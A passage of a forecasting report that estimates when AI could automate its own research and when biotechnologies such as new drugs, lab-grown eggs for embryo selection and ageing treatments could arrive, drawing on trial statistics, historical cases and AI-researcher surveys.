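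| Method | What it assumes | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing experiments keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | AI keeps taking over research tasks as in Anthropic's published graph | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each point on the capabilities index adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
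| Davidson's toy model | Better algorithms alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Full model, matched to METR | AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of the simple methods extend the recent trend without accounting for further automation speeding it up, so their dates will be too late if this feedback loop is getting stronger. The labour method also depends on staff reports, so its date could be too early if staff exaggerate more than they used to.

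The full model simulates the loop many times with different settings. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November, and the median arrival in those was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the date moved later, because in a typical simulation that reached 1.7 by November, AI's contribution had been growing even faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

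This filtering is a reasonable way to use new evidence, but it puts great weight on settings that the group had considered unlikely in August. If the model failed because its structure is wrong, selecting its fastest simulations won't fix it. The group looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion.

The dates span about 16 months, which understates the uncertainty. METR's estimate, the staff reports and the automation graph all come from one company, Anthropic, so someone who doubts its data has reason to doubt several rows of the table. Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates the same graph and projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. This projection agrees with the table partly because it uses the same data.

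The group's 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows it, depends even more on AI speeding up its own development. Suppose a forecaster gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 75% chance of arriving in 2027 and Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 50% chance. The forecaster must then think that if the first arrives in 2027, the second has a two-in-three chance of following before the year ends. That is plausible if each round of research is much shorter than the last, but much less so if AI masters its own field quickly and still needs data from law, medicine or management that is slow to collect.

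The absence of a Superhuman AI Researcher in March 2027 would be only modest evidence against these forecasts. Someone whose median is February 2027 already gives a 50% chance that it won't have arrived by then.

### Is the loop strong enough?

Ramez Naam, a technology writer who is usually optimistic about progress, disputes that AI's help can sustain further acceleration. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On a scale where 1 is self-sustaining, today's loop has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. By the formula above, AI would then raise the long-run pace of progress by only 11% to 25%.

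Naam starts from OpenAI's data, in which AI can reliably complete only short pieces of research. He argues that greater capability brings diminishing returns, and that keeping progress at the same pace takes exponentially more chips and money. Better AI may therefore be needed just to keep progress from slowing. That would explain how AI could do a growing share of the work while the trend stayed straight. Naam also saw no sign of acceleration in September, but he admitted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

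METR's findings weaken Naam's estimate more than his conclusion. A lasting 1.7-fold speed-up would imply a strength of 0.41, which is at least twice his figure but less than half of what the loop needs to sustain itself. The 0.41 could be too low if AI's contribution is still growing, or too high if that contribution rose in a burst when coding agents became useful.

Repeating METR's measurement in late 2027 would do much to settle this, provided Anthropic also disclosed how much its computing power for experiments had grown. If the pace had fallen back to 1.25 times the old rate or less, Naam would be right about the loop's strength. If it had stayed near 2 times the old rate, that would suggest a strong loop that still falls short of an explosion. If it had passed 3 times with no unusual growth in chips, that would seriously weaken his argument.

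According to Noahpinion's summary of evidence from the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. Garicano and Imas also fitted an economic model to recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

Growth can speed up even if ideas get harder to find. In the first row of the table of doublings, growth speeds up even though each doubling takes 50% more work than the last. For Garicano and Imas to be right, difficulty has to rise faster than AI's research effort. Past spending is evidence about the difficulty, but people did most of the work in that period, so we can't use it to estimate how much effort a future AI will add.

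The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects automated AI research to speed up progress a great deal. He calculates that an automated researcher working ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do about 50 times as much work in a week. If the number of chips for experiments stayed fixed, and labour and chips had equal weight as in Cotra's estimate, 50 times the labour would make algorithms improve only about seven times as fast. That would still be a very large change, and whether it lasted would depend on how quickly new ideas became harder to find.

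The best test would measure the effort needed for successive improvements of equal size. Each time a developer halved the computation needed to reach a given result, it could record how long that took and how much computation its experiments used. If the halvings came closer together during 2027 while experiment computation grew at its usual rate, AI's research effort would be rising faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. Longer gaps despite much more automation would support Garicano and Imas. Developers know these numbers, but Anthropic kept them, among other details, out of METR's public report.

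### Small improvements and rare ideas

In an interview recorded in July 2026 and published by Wiblin, Toby Ord says that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible. He accepts that AI may speed up research, but doubts that more of the same kind of research will be enough. Much depends on whether progress comes mainly from hill climbing, which means making small changes and keeping those that help, or from rare new ideas. One of his examples is connectionism, the approach of building intelligence from networks of simple units. Today's AI may be able to do hill climbing, but Ord thinks it hasn't yet shown that it can produce such ideas.

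In the small model, this would mean AI adds effort to only one kind of research. Progress could speed up for a while as AI worked through the small improvements, then slow to the rate at which people had new ideas.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, thinks that hill climbing will achieve a lot because computers can check many of the results in AI research. These include how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. AI has advanced fastest in fields with such checks, including mathematics. Patel also paid for a study of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The study compared data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better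 and generated more of it artificially, which AI might soon do.

The study is useful evidence about the period it covers, but it starts two years after the invention of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, so it leaves out the clearest recent example of a rare idea. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that choosing the right measure is most of the work. Her objection has some support from METR, which, according to Infobae, warns that Anthropic's index may overstate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check.

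The strongest evidence in 2027 against Ord's view would be a new training method or network design that an AI conceived and a leading company adopted because it worked far better. A sharp, lasting acceleration without any such idea would also count against it, since it would mean small improvements were enough. Ord's view would gain support if AI ran most experiments at a leading company but the gains shrank, and progress picked up again only after people had a new idea.

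Ord has a separate reason to expect a delay after AI becomes highly intelligent. He compares such a system to an exceptionally bright graduate who could take an entry-level job in any field but has no experience of running a large company. Some of that experience takes calendar time, because even many copies can't learn from events that haven't happened yet. He puts the delay between six months and 20 years, depending on the job. This matters little for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which may already have the experience it needs from AI research, but it is a serious reason to doubt that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive in the same year. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, though he can't rule out its arrival within months.

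### Google DeepMind's two statements

Google DeepMind's experience suggests that AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its progress. In October 2026 the company reported no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computation and investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

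This gives reason to doubt that faster programming leads to faster progress. If people still have to direct most changes, or if researchers mainly wait for experiments to finish, faster programming may not bring the next model much sooner. This doesn't contradict METR's estimate, which covers only Anthropic and was lower when METR included every developer's models. Anthropic may have better internal models or use them more. More of its acceleration may also come from extra computation for experiments than METR thinks.

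Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, sounded different a few weeks later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that, in an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains. He meant AI that helps to build its successors, which is a much weaker condition than AI doing the research by itself. AI's help could have been a major cause of the gains even if it only kept progress on its old trend. The pace may also have changed after the period covered by the October report's data.

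An updated version of Google DeepMind's index would be better evidence than either statement. If the index rose clearly faster in 2027, after allowing for extra computation and investment, the evidence for acceleration would no longer depend on one company's data. If it continued on its previous trend while AI took over most of the work of directing the research as well as the coding, forecasters would have to explain why that automation had made so little difference.

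## Why biotechnology takes long, and what could shorten it

AI researchers can run thousands of experiments in a week, but a trial that has to follow patients for two years can't finish sooner. Treatments also have to go through their stages in order, since doctors can't test a drug on patients until it has passed animal tests, and companies can't sell it until the trials are over. Forecasters can therefore estimate when a treatment will arrive by estimating how long each remaining stage will take and adding the results.

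A typical drug goes through discovery, animal studies, human trials, approval and adoption. Discovery means finding a target, usually a protein that the disease depends on, and then a molecule that acts on that target.

### Adding up the stages

The table covers the stages from the first human trial to approval. The trial lengths come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The averages and success rates come from a 2021 study by the American industry group BIO.

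| Stage | Length of the trial | Average time in the stage, 2011–2020 | Share that moved on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: safety and dose, 20–100 people | Several months | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2: first signs of benefit, up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3: proof of benefit, 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review by the regulator | – | 1.3 years | 91% |

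By the FDA's figures, a drug could go from its first human trial to approval in three to eight years. The drugs in BIO's study took 10.5 years on average, because companies also have to recruit patients, analyse results, raise money and agree on the next trial with the regulator. Before that, finding a candidate normally takes three to four years (Singh, 2026, *AI in drug discovery*) and animal tests take a year or two, so the total from target to approval is about 15 years.

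Multiplying the shares in the last column gives a 7.9% chance that a drug entering phase 1 will reach approval. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* gives a similar figure of 8.5% for 2000–2018, ranging from 4.1% for cancer drugs to 17.8% for blood disease drugs. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* puts the overall success rate at around 12% and reports it has changed little in decades. For cell and gene therapies, *Forecasting the potential impact of cell and gene therapies in France* uses chances of approval of 10.8% from phase 1, 16% from phase 2 and 44.1% from phase 3.

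These rates depend on which drugs researchers count and how long they follow them. *A cross-sectional study on the first-in-human trials of anticancer drugs* found that 10.3% of the cancer drugs first tested on people in the United States between 2007 and 2017 had received approval, more than twice the 4.1% above. That share could rise, since most of the others were still in development or had an unknown status.

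Success in animals is weak evidence that a treatment will work in people. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* examined 1,257 rodent studies of treatments for acute injuries and found that 20% led to human trials. Of 83 drugs that reached trials and had enough data to classify, only three were new drugs approved for the injury studied.

Adding up the stage lengths gives the arrival date only if a current candidate succeeds. If each of n candidates has an independent chance p of approval, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 8.5%, eight candidates give a 51% chance and 26 give 90%. But candidates that act on the same target often fail together, and researchers may then have to start again with a new target. A forecaster might reasonably put some probability on the date when the current group would finish and most of the rest at least a decade later.

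### Three treatments, from idea to approval

Gene therapy treats a disease by giving cells a working copy of a gene. Two American scientists set out the case for it in 1972, and the first approved trial began in 1990 with a four-year-old girl who had an inherited immune deficiency. At BIO's average pace, an approved treatment would have followed around 2001.

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial in 1999. French doctors restored the immune systems of several boys soon afterwards, but some of the boys developed leukaemia because the new gene had landed next to one that can cause cancer. Researchers had to develop safer viruses for carrying genes into cells. China approved a gene therapy for cancer in 2003, Europe approved its first gene therapy in 2012, and the United States approved its first for an inherited disease in December 2017. The US approval came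 27 years after the first gene therapy trial, mostly because problems in human trials had sent researchers back to the discovery stage.

Britain authorised a messenger-RNA vaccine against the new coronavirus 11 months after the virus's genome was published, but 30 years after the technology first worked in mice. These vaccines give cells temporary instructions for making a piece of a virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. In 1990, researchers first got mice to make a protein from injected messenger RNA. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman found in 2005 how to stop the RNA from causing so much inflammation, and the first human trial of such a vaccine against an infectious disease began in 2013. Chinese scientists published the coronavirus genome in January 2020, the first volunteer received a vaccine in March, and Britain authorised one on 2 December.

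The final 11 months were also unusually fast. Companies overlapped their trial phases, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The virus was so common that enough volunteers caught it within months to show the difference between vaccine and placebo. Even then, a key FDA meeting took place almost a month after the phase 3 results were announced (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*). One possible reason is that the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

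CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists can program to cut DNA at a chosen place. Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues showed how to do this in a June 2012 paper, and other groups had used it to edit human cells by early 2013. Doctors treated the first trial patients with the CRISPR treatment now called Casgevy in 2019. Britain approved it for two inherited blood diseases in November 2023, a little over 11 years after the paper.

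Casgevy was quick because much of the work had already been done. In 2008, researchers had identified the genetic switch it turns off, and doctors could edit a patient's blood stem cells outside the body and return them by an established transplant procedure. The benefit also showed quickly, since people who had suffered several pain crises a year stopped having them. Adoption is slower because patients need chemotherapy first and the US list price is $2.2 million.

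A forecaster in 2012 should have asked which parts of a treatment were still missing. For these blood diseases, the missing part was mainly the editing tool. Brain diseases also lacked a way to deliver the tool, because doctors can't take brain cells out and put them back.

### Cheap sequencing and expensive drugs

Sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the cost at about $500 by 2016, which means the price halved roughly every ten months. If the price of reading DNA had been the main obstacle in medicine, new treatments should have become much cheaper as well.

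Jack Scannell and colleagues showed in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the name of Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip). The decline has since levelled off, but drugs remain expensive to develop. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives an average of $704 million per new drug, with published estimates ranging from $318 million to $2.8 billion.

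The breakdown in *Costs of Drug Development* helps to explain why cheap sequencing made so little difference.

| Part of the cost of an average new drug | Millions of 2018 dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the drug itself | 173 | 20% |
| Developing the drugs that failed | 343 | 39% |
| Return that investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited | 363 | 41% |

About 80% of the cost of developing a new drug comes from failure and delay. Cheaper sequencing helps researchers find more genes linked to a disease, but it doesn't show whether a molecule that acts on one of them will help patients, and it doesn't shorten phase 3 trials. Scannell's group also noted that new drugs have to improve on a growing stock of good, cheap older ones, and that regulators have become more cautious after each drug that turned out to be harmful.

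Genetics has still helped drug development. A 2024 study in *Nature* found that drugs whose targets had genetic evidence behind them were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. Patients benefit slowly, because a target found in 2015 may not lead to an approved drug until around 2030. Forecasters can use the price trend of an input to estimate when a treatment will arrive only if that input is what is delaying the treatment.

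### Raising intelligence with lab-grown eggs

Embryo selection is a good test of stage-by-stage estimation because part of it already exists. A clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), reads their DNA and calculates a polygenic score for each, which adds up thousands of small genetic effects to predict a trait. The parents then have the embryo with the best score implanted. *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* (Martschenko and Trejo, 2026) describes companies that already sell this service. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of breast cancer scores, does not support using such screening on its own in routine care, because nobody has yet established its long-term effects on children's health.

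In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) thought that selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years. They expected much larger effects if scientists could grow human eggs and sperm from stem cells, which can turn into other cell types. Parents could then choose from hundreds of embryos, because a blood or skin sample could supply as many eggs as they wanted.

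The expected gain from picking the best-scoring embryo is roughly:

gain in IQ points = 15 × k × √(R² / 2)

The standard deviation of IQ is 15, and k is how many standard deviations the highest of n random draws lies above the average (1.54 for ten embryos and 2.51 for a hundred). R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains after researchers remove the effects of family background. The formula halves R² because siblings differ genetically half as much as unrelated people.

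| Embryos | R² of 4.9% | R² of 14% | R² of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 10.0 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 12.9 | 24.3 |

The 50% column assumes a nearly perfect polygenic score. It matches Shulman and Bostrom's result of 11.5 points for the best of ten embryos, which *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reproduces. The other two columns use figures from a sceptical essay, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, which gives 4.9% for existing polygenic scores for IQ and 14% as the most that scores of this kind could reach. *How to Make Superbabies*, whose writer is far more enthusiastic, has nearly the same numbers as the 14% column, with about 6 points from ten embryos and 10.5 from a hundred. Estimates of what the technology could do are therefore fairly close, even among people who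 disagree about whether to pursue it.

Genetic prediction of cognitive ability has improved more slowly than some expected. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) forecast useful prediction "perhaps within the next decade", and a gain of a full standard deviation from choosing among ten embryos. That decade has passed, and the realistic gain is a quarter to two-fifths of a standard deviation. In *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, a combined genetic score explained 12% of the variation in general ability at age 25, though part of that may come from family circumstances. The historian Emily Merchant says in a UC Davis article that a genetic score for years of education explains about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings.

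Lab-grown eggs would make embryo selection more effective and allow it to be repeated. Gwern calculated that selecting among ten embryos with a 2016 score would gain about 3 points in theory, but only 0.4 to 0.7 for real IVF patients, who start with few eggs and lose many embryos along the way. A large supply of eggs would remove most of that loss. In iterated selection, a laboratory would turn cells from the best embryos into new eggs and sperm, cross them and select again. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that each generation would take six months or less. Five rounds at 6 points each would add two and a half years and give at most 30 points, because the gains would shrink as selection used up the genetic variation.

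### When the children would grow up

The first stage is making the eggs. Katsuhiko Hayashi's group produced healthy mouse pups from eggs made from stem cells in 2016. In 2026, the American company Conception reported making early human egg cells that have started but not finished developing (*The first early human eggs from stem cells*). When a user of X asked whether to hold off on freezing more eggs, the company's chief executive replied that freezing was probably still a good idea (Raj 2026, *US startup creates human egg cells from stem cells*). According to a September 2026 review, *Female Reproductive System Assembloids in Health and Disease*, nobody has yet made fully working human eggs or sperm this way. Work on other primates is also at an early stage (*From Somatic Cells to Offspring*), so researchers can't yet run the most informative animal tests.

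In 2025, a team in Oregon tried another route, putting the nuclei of skin cells into donor eggs. About ten of the resulting eggs grew into embryos that lasted several days, but had many abnormalities. Paula Amato, one of the researchers, expected the technique to take at least ten years to reach patients, according to Observador's *Cientistas avançam no tratamento da infertilidade criando óvulos artificiais* (2025). This route still needs a donor egg each time, so it wouldn't supply hundreds of embryos.

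Getting a biotechnology approved could take as long as the research behind it. *Stem cell-derived gametes* argues that clinical use may be more than a decade away, and that the trials alone could last "several years (if not decades)". Researchers would need evidence from monkeys and human embryos, then from pregnancies, and would want to follow the children's health. The eggs would also vary from patient to patient, so good results for one patient would be weak evidence about the next.

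The third stage is waiting for the children to grow up. Genetic scores predict almost nothing about ability in infancy, so early tests of the children couldn't show whether selection had worked. Researchers can check the scores on adult siblings without waiting, but a more intelligent generation would have little effect on the world until its members start work.

The table gives illustrative values for each stage, counted from the end of 2026.

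| Stage | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making healthy human eggs from stem cells | 4 years | 8 years | 20 years |
| Safety tests, trials and approval | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Pregnancy and growing up (to 18, 25 or 30) | 19 years | 26 years | 31 years |
| Total | 28 years | 44 years | 71 years |
| Date | 2054 | 2070 | 2097 |

The first row is the least certain. Gwern noted that this research has no price curve or growth law that a forecaster could extend. The low values for the first two rows put approval at the end of 2035, close to Amato's minimum. An Effective Altruism Forum page, *iterated embryo selection*, cites a median of 2033 from the forecasting site Metaculus, but that forecast is for the first birth, which could happen in a country with loose rules well before approval elsewhere.

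Adding the three low values makes the total look more uncertain than it is, because the three stages are unlikely to all go unusually fast. If each range is an 80% interval and the stages are independent, the forecaster can square each stage's distance from its middle value, add the squares and take the square root. Below the middle, the distances are 4, 5 and 7 years, which combine to 9.5. Above it, they are 12, 10 and 5 years, which combine to 16.4. The 80% interval then runs from about 2061 to 2087 instead of 2054 to 2097. The stages aren't fully independent, since eggs that are hard to make will probably also be hard to prove safe, so the right interval is between these two.

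All these dates assume that someone finishes the project. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and many people expected human cloning to follow, but as far as anyone knows it never has. With a 25% chance that bans or lack of money stop lab-grown eggs for good, the chance of a grown-up generation by 2070 falls from 50% to about 38%.

Wide adoption would come later still. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, and 45 years later IVF accounted for about 2.6% of American births. Surveys cited in *iterated embryo selection* found that 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom noted that Americans had also disapproved of IVF before the first birth and changed their minds soon after it. But people who approve of a treatment don't necessarily want it for themselves, and parents who can conceive naturally have little reason to go through IVF for a few IQ points.

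### Treatments for ageing

Regulators have not approved any drug to slow ageing, partly because they approve drugs for particular diseases and don't class ageing as one. Another reason is that a trial measuring how long healthy people live would take decades.

American researchers proposed a way around both problems in 2015. Their trial would give the diabetes drug metformin to 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 and follow them for six years to see how soon they developed a new disease of old age. The trial had not begun by 2025, largely because metformin is a cheap generic that no company would profit from testing. If it started in 2027, it would finish in about 2035, after recruitment, six years of treatment and a year of review. Metformin could skip the early trial phases because doctors have used it for decades, so a new drug would take longer.

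Companies developing drugs against aging have tested them on single diseases first, with poor results so far. In 2019 resTORbio stopped developing its leading drug, which was meant to strengthen old people's immune systems, after it failed in a phase 3 trial. In 2020 Unity Biotechnology's drug for clearing worn-out cells did no better than a placebo in arthritic knees. A newer approach, partial reprogramming, tries to return old cells to a younger state without changing what kind of cell they are. In January 2026 the FDA cleared Life Biosciences to begin the first human trial of this approach, for diseases of the optic nerve.

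Enthusiasts have repeatedly expected faster progress. Aubrey de Grey, then at Cambridge, wrote for the BBC in December 2004 that his whole plan for repairing the damage of ageing should work in mice within ten years, and might take only another ten in people. Both dates have passed without either result. The inventor Ray Kurzweil said in 2016 that by around 2029 medicine would add a year to people's life expectancy every year. A treatment with that effect would have to be near the end of phase 3 today, and none is in trials.

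The same check improves the rough prior of 5% to 20% that a drug that slows ageing will be approved by the end of 2046. A new drug that enters phase 1 in 2027 and moves at the average pace would be approved in 2037 or 2038, so almost all of the probability belongs between 2037 and 2046. The most useful shortcut would be a blood test that reliably showed within a year or two whether a drug had slowed ageing. Several candidate tests exist, but proving that a change in the test result means fewer deaths would itself require a long study.

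### Uses that skip trials and approval

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. This was six years after the CRISPR paper and five years before the first approved CRISPR treatment. He was faster because he went ahead without the safety evidence that other researchers were waiting for, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for it.

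People who mean to do harm face even fewer delays, because they don't need to show that anything is safe, get a regulator's approval or find willing patients. A harmful use can therefore be ready at about the point where a medicine would begin trials. Defences such as vaccines usually still have to go through trials, which is a reason to start on them before the threat is certain.

### How far AI could shorten the stages

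MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Humanity's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast as human thinking. This growth has little effect while AI does a small amount of research, but once AI's effort rivals that of humans, total research effort starts growing at roughly AI's rate, which leads to faster discovery.

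Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar claim about medicine in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expected powerful AI to bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years of its arrival, and thought this might include doubling the human lifespan to about 150. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more cautious. They expect the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and computational biology, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development.

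The record so far fits the cautious version. The clearest case is rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs, because AI chose both the target and the molecule. Singh reports that its makers had a candidate after 18 months instead of the usual three to four years. In a phase 2 trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the top dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. Phase 3 began in September 2026 with about 320 patients, and results are expected around October 2029. AI has thus saved about two years, but the trial that will show whether the drug works is expected to take about three.

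No AI-discovered drug had won full FDA approval by October 2026. The closest is the psoriasis pill zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027. Nimbus found the molecule with physics simulations and machine learning, though its research chief declines to call it an AI drug. In its two main trials, about 70% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12% on placebo.

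The next table shows how different kinds of help would change the 15.5 years from target to approval. The last column assumes that trials run back to back and that their lengths fall in the middle of the FDA's ranges.

| Stage | Today | Candidate in 18 months | Candidate at once | Also no waiting between trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a candidate | 3.5 years | 1.5 years | 0 | 0 |
| Animal work | 1.5 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
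| Trials and review | 10.5 years | 10.5 years | 10.5 years | 5 years |
| Total | 15.5 years | 13.5 years | 12 years | 6.5 years |

Organising trials better would save more time than perfect drug design. According to a McKinsey report cited by KSL, investment in AI drug discovery more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, to $8.4 billion, but most of it goes to tasks such as designing molecules, where the technology already works best.

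AI could also reduce failures. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45% of drugs from companies built around AI get through phase 2, against 29% across the industry, though the data are limited. If success rates in the other phases stayed the same, this would raise the overall chance of approval from 7.9% to 12.3%, and a company would need about eight candidates per approved drug instead of thirteen. Each drug would take as long as before, but the first success against a given disease would probably come sooner.

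Some companies now simulate trials before running them. BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up, shared forecasts for six large trials with Reuters before the results came out and got five right, according to KSL. Coin tosses would do that well 11% of the time, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive. Such simulations could persuade a company to drop a weak drug early, which saves money and patients' time. Regulators would still want real trials of the remaining drugs.

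Amodei's best argument is that trials are slow partly because most drugs don't work very well. By a standard rule, a trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the drug's effect in standard deviations. That means 256 patients per group for an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation, but only 16 for an effect of a full standard deviation. If AI designs much better drugs, trials of their benefits can be much smaller, and often shorter. Zasocitinib may reach the market about seven years after its discovery in 2020, much sooner than the average drug.

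The rule doesn't apply to safety. However well a drug works, a trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that strikes one patient in a thousand. If the harm takes five years to develop, the trial must last at least that long. AI might predict some of these harms from a drug's chemistry, but regulators would want to see such predictions come true for many drugs before relying on them.

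Regulation is the part people could change fastest. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a deadly metabolic disease using gene editing designed for his mutation, about six months after they started work on it. The FDA allowed this because he was a single patient with few other options. In autumn 2026, the agency announced new measures to speed up trials. Governments showed in 2020 that they can go much further in an emergency, though the speed of those trials also depended on the disease being so widespread that enough participants caught it within months.

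AI can't shorten the growing-up stage at all. If AI cut the time needed to make human eggs from stem cells from eight years to two, and the time to approve them from ten to five, the middle estimate for the first grown-up generation would move only from 2070 to 2059, because pregnancy and growing up would still take 26 of the 33 remaining years. AI could save much more time by finding a treatment that raised intelligence in adults, which would still need trials but could benefit people as soon as it was approved.

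## What experts and forecasters expect, and how to combine them

Every method so far requires some judgement, such as how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or how quickly new ideas in AI research get harder to find. An expert who names a date has already made those judgements, and may have used information that no public model includes, such as results from unreleased systems. But most experts watch the same public trends as everyone else, so an expert's date is only partly new evidence.

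### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known series of surveys comes from AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, which received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that nothing seriously disrupted science, and to ignore how long companies would take to adopt the machines.

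Each person gave three points on a distribution, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached a 10% chance in 2027 and a 50% chance in 2047.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 wave, which had only 352 respondents. AI Impacts published the newest wave in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The last two columns give the year in which the average chance reached 50%, first for machines that can do every task and then for machines that can do every job.

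| Year of survey | Respondents | Every task | Every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The expected date for AI to do every task barely moved in six years, then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. Respondents from the two original venues gave much the same answers as those from the four that AI Impacts added in 2023, so the wider sample doesn't explain the shift. Forecasts for concrete steps towards that point changed much less. The dates for 32 narrower tasks included in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

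Respondents gave the 2042 figure in December 2024, so it doesn't reflect the last two years of progress. The 2023 survey also covered work that self-improving AI would have to do. For example, respondents expected it would be 19 years before AI could research and write a high-quality machine learning paper.

### Tasks and jobs

In every survey wave, respondents put full automation of jobs at least half a century after full automation of tasks. But a job is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should also be able to do every job.

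Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined the individual answers from the 2023 survey. Among people who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median chance was 50% within 40 years for those asked about tasks, but 10% within 50 years for those asked about jobs. The survey assigned people to questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views.

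Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. The people asked about jobs began by considering truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job that machines would take over last, which may have made the obstacles more vivid. Some may have thought about when employers would actually replace people, despite the instructions. Adamczewski pooled the answers to the two questions and took the median for each year, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. These figures summarize the responses fairly, but they don't show which group was closer to the truth.

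A smaller change in wording also affected the answers. Half of the respondents named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance of arrival within fixed numbers of years. For AI that can do every task, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. Grace and colleagues weighted the two versions equally because nobody knows which is more accurate.

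With a looser definition, many researchers think the technology already exists. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, defined as AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. PlayTech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought it already existed, another 44% expected it within five years, and 26% thought AI could already improve itself recursively. The sample is small, but differences this large probably come mostly from the definition.

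### Who answers

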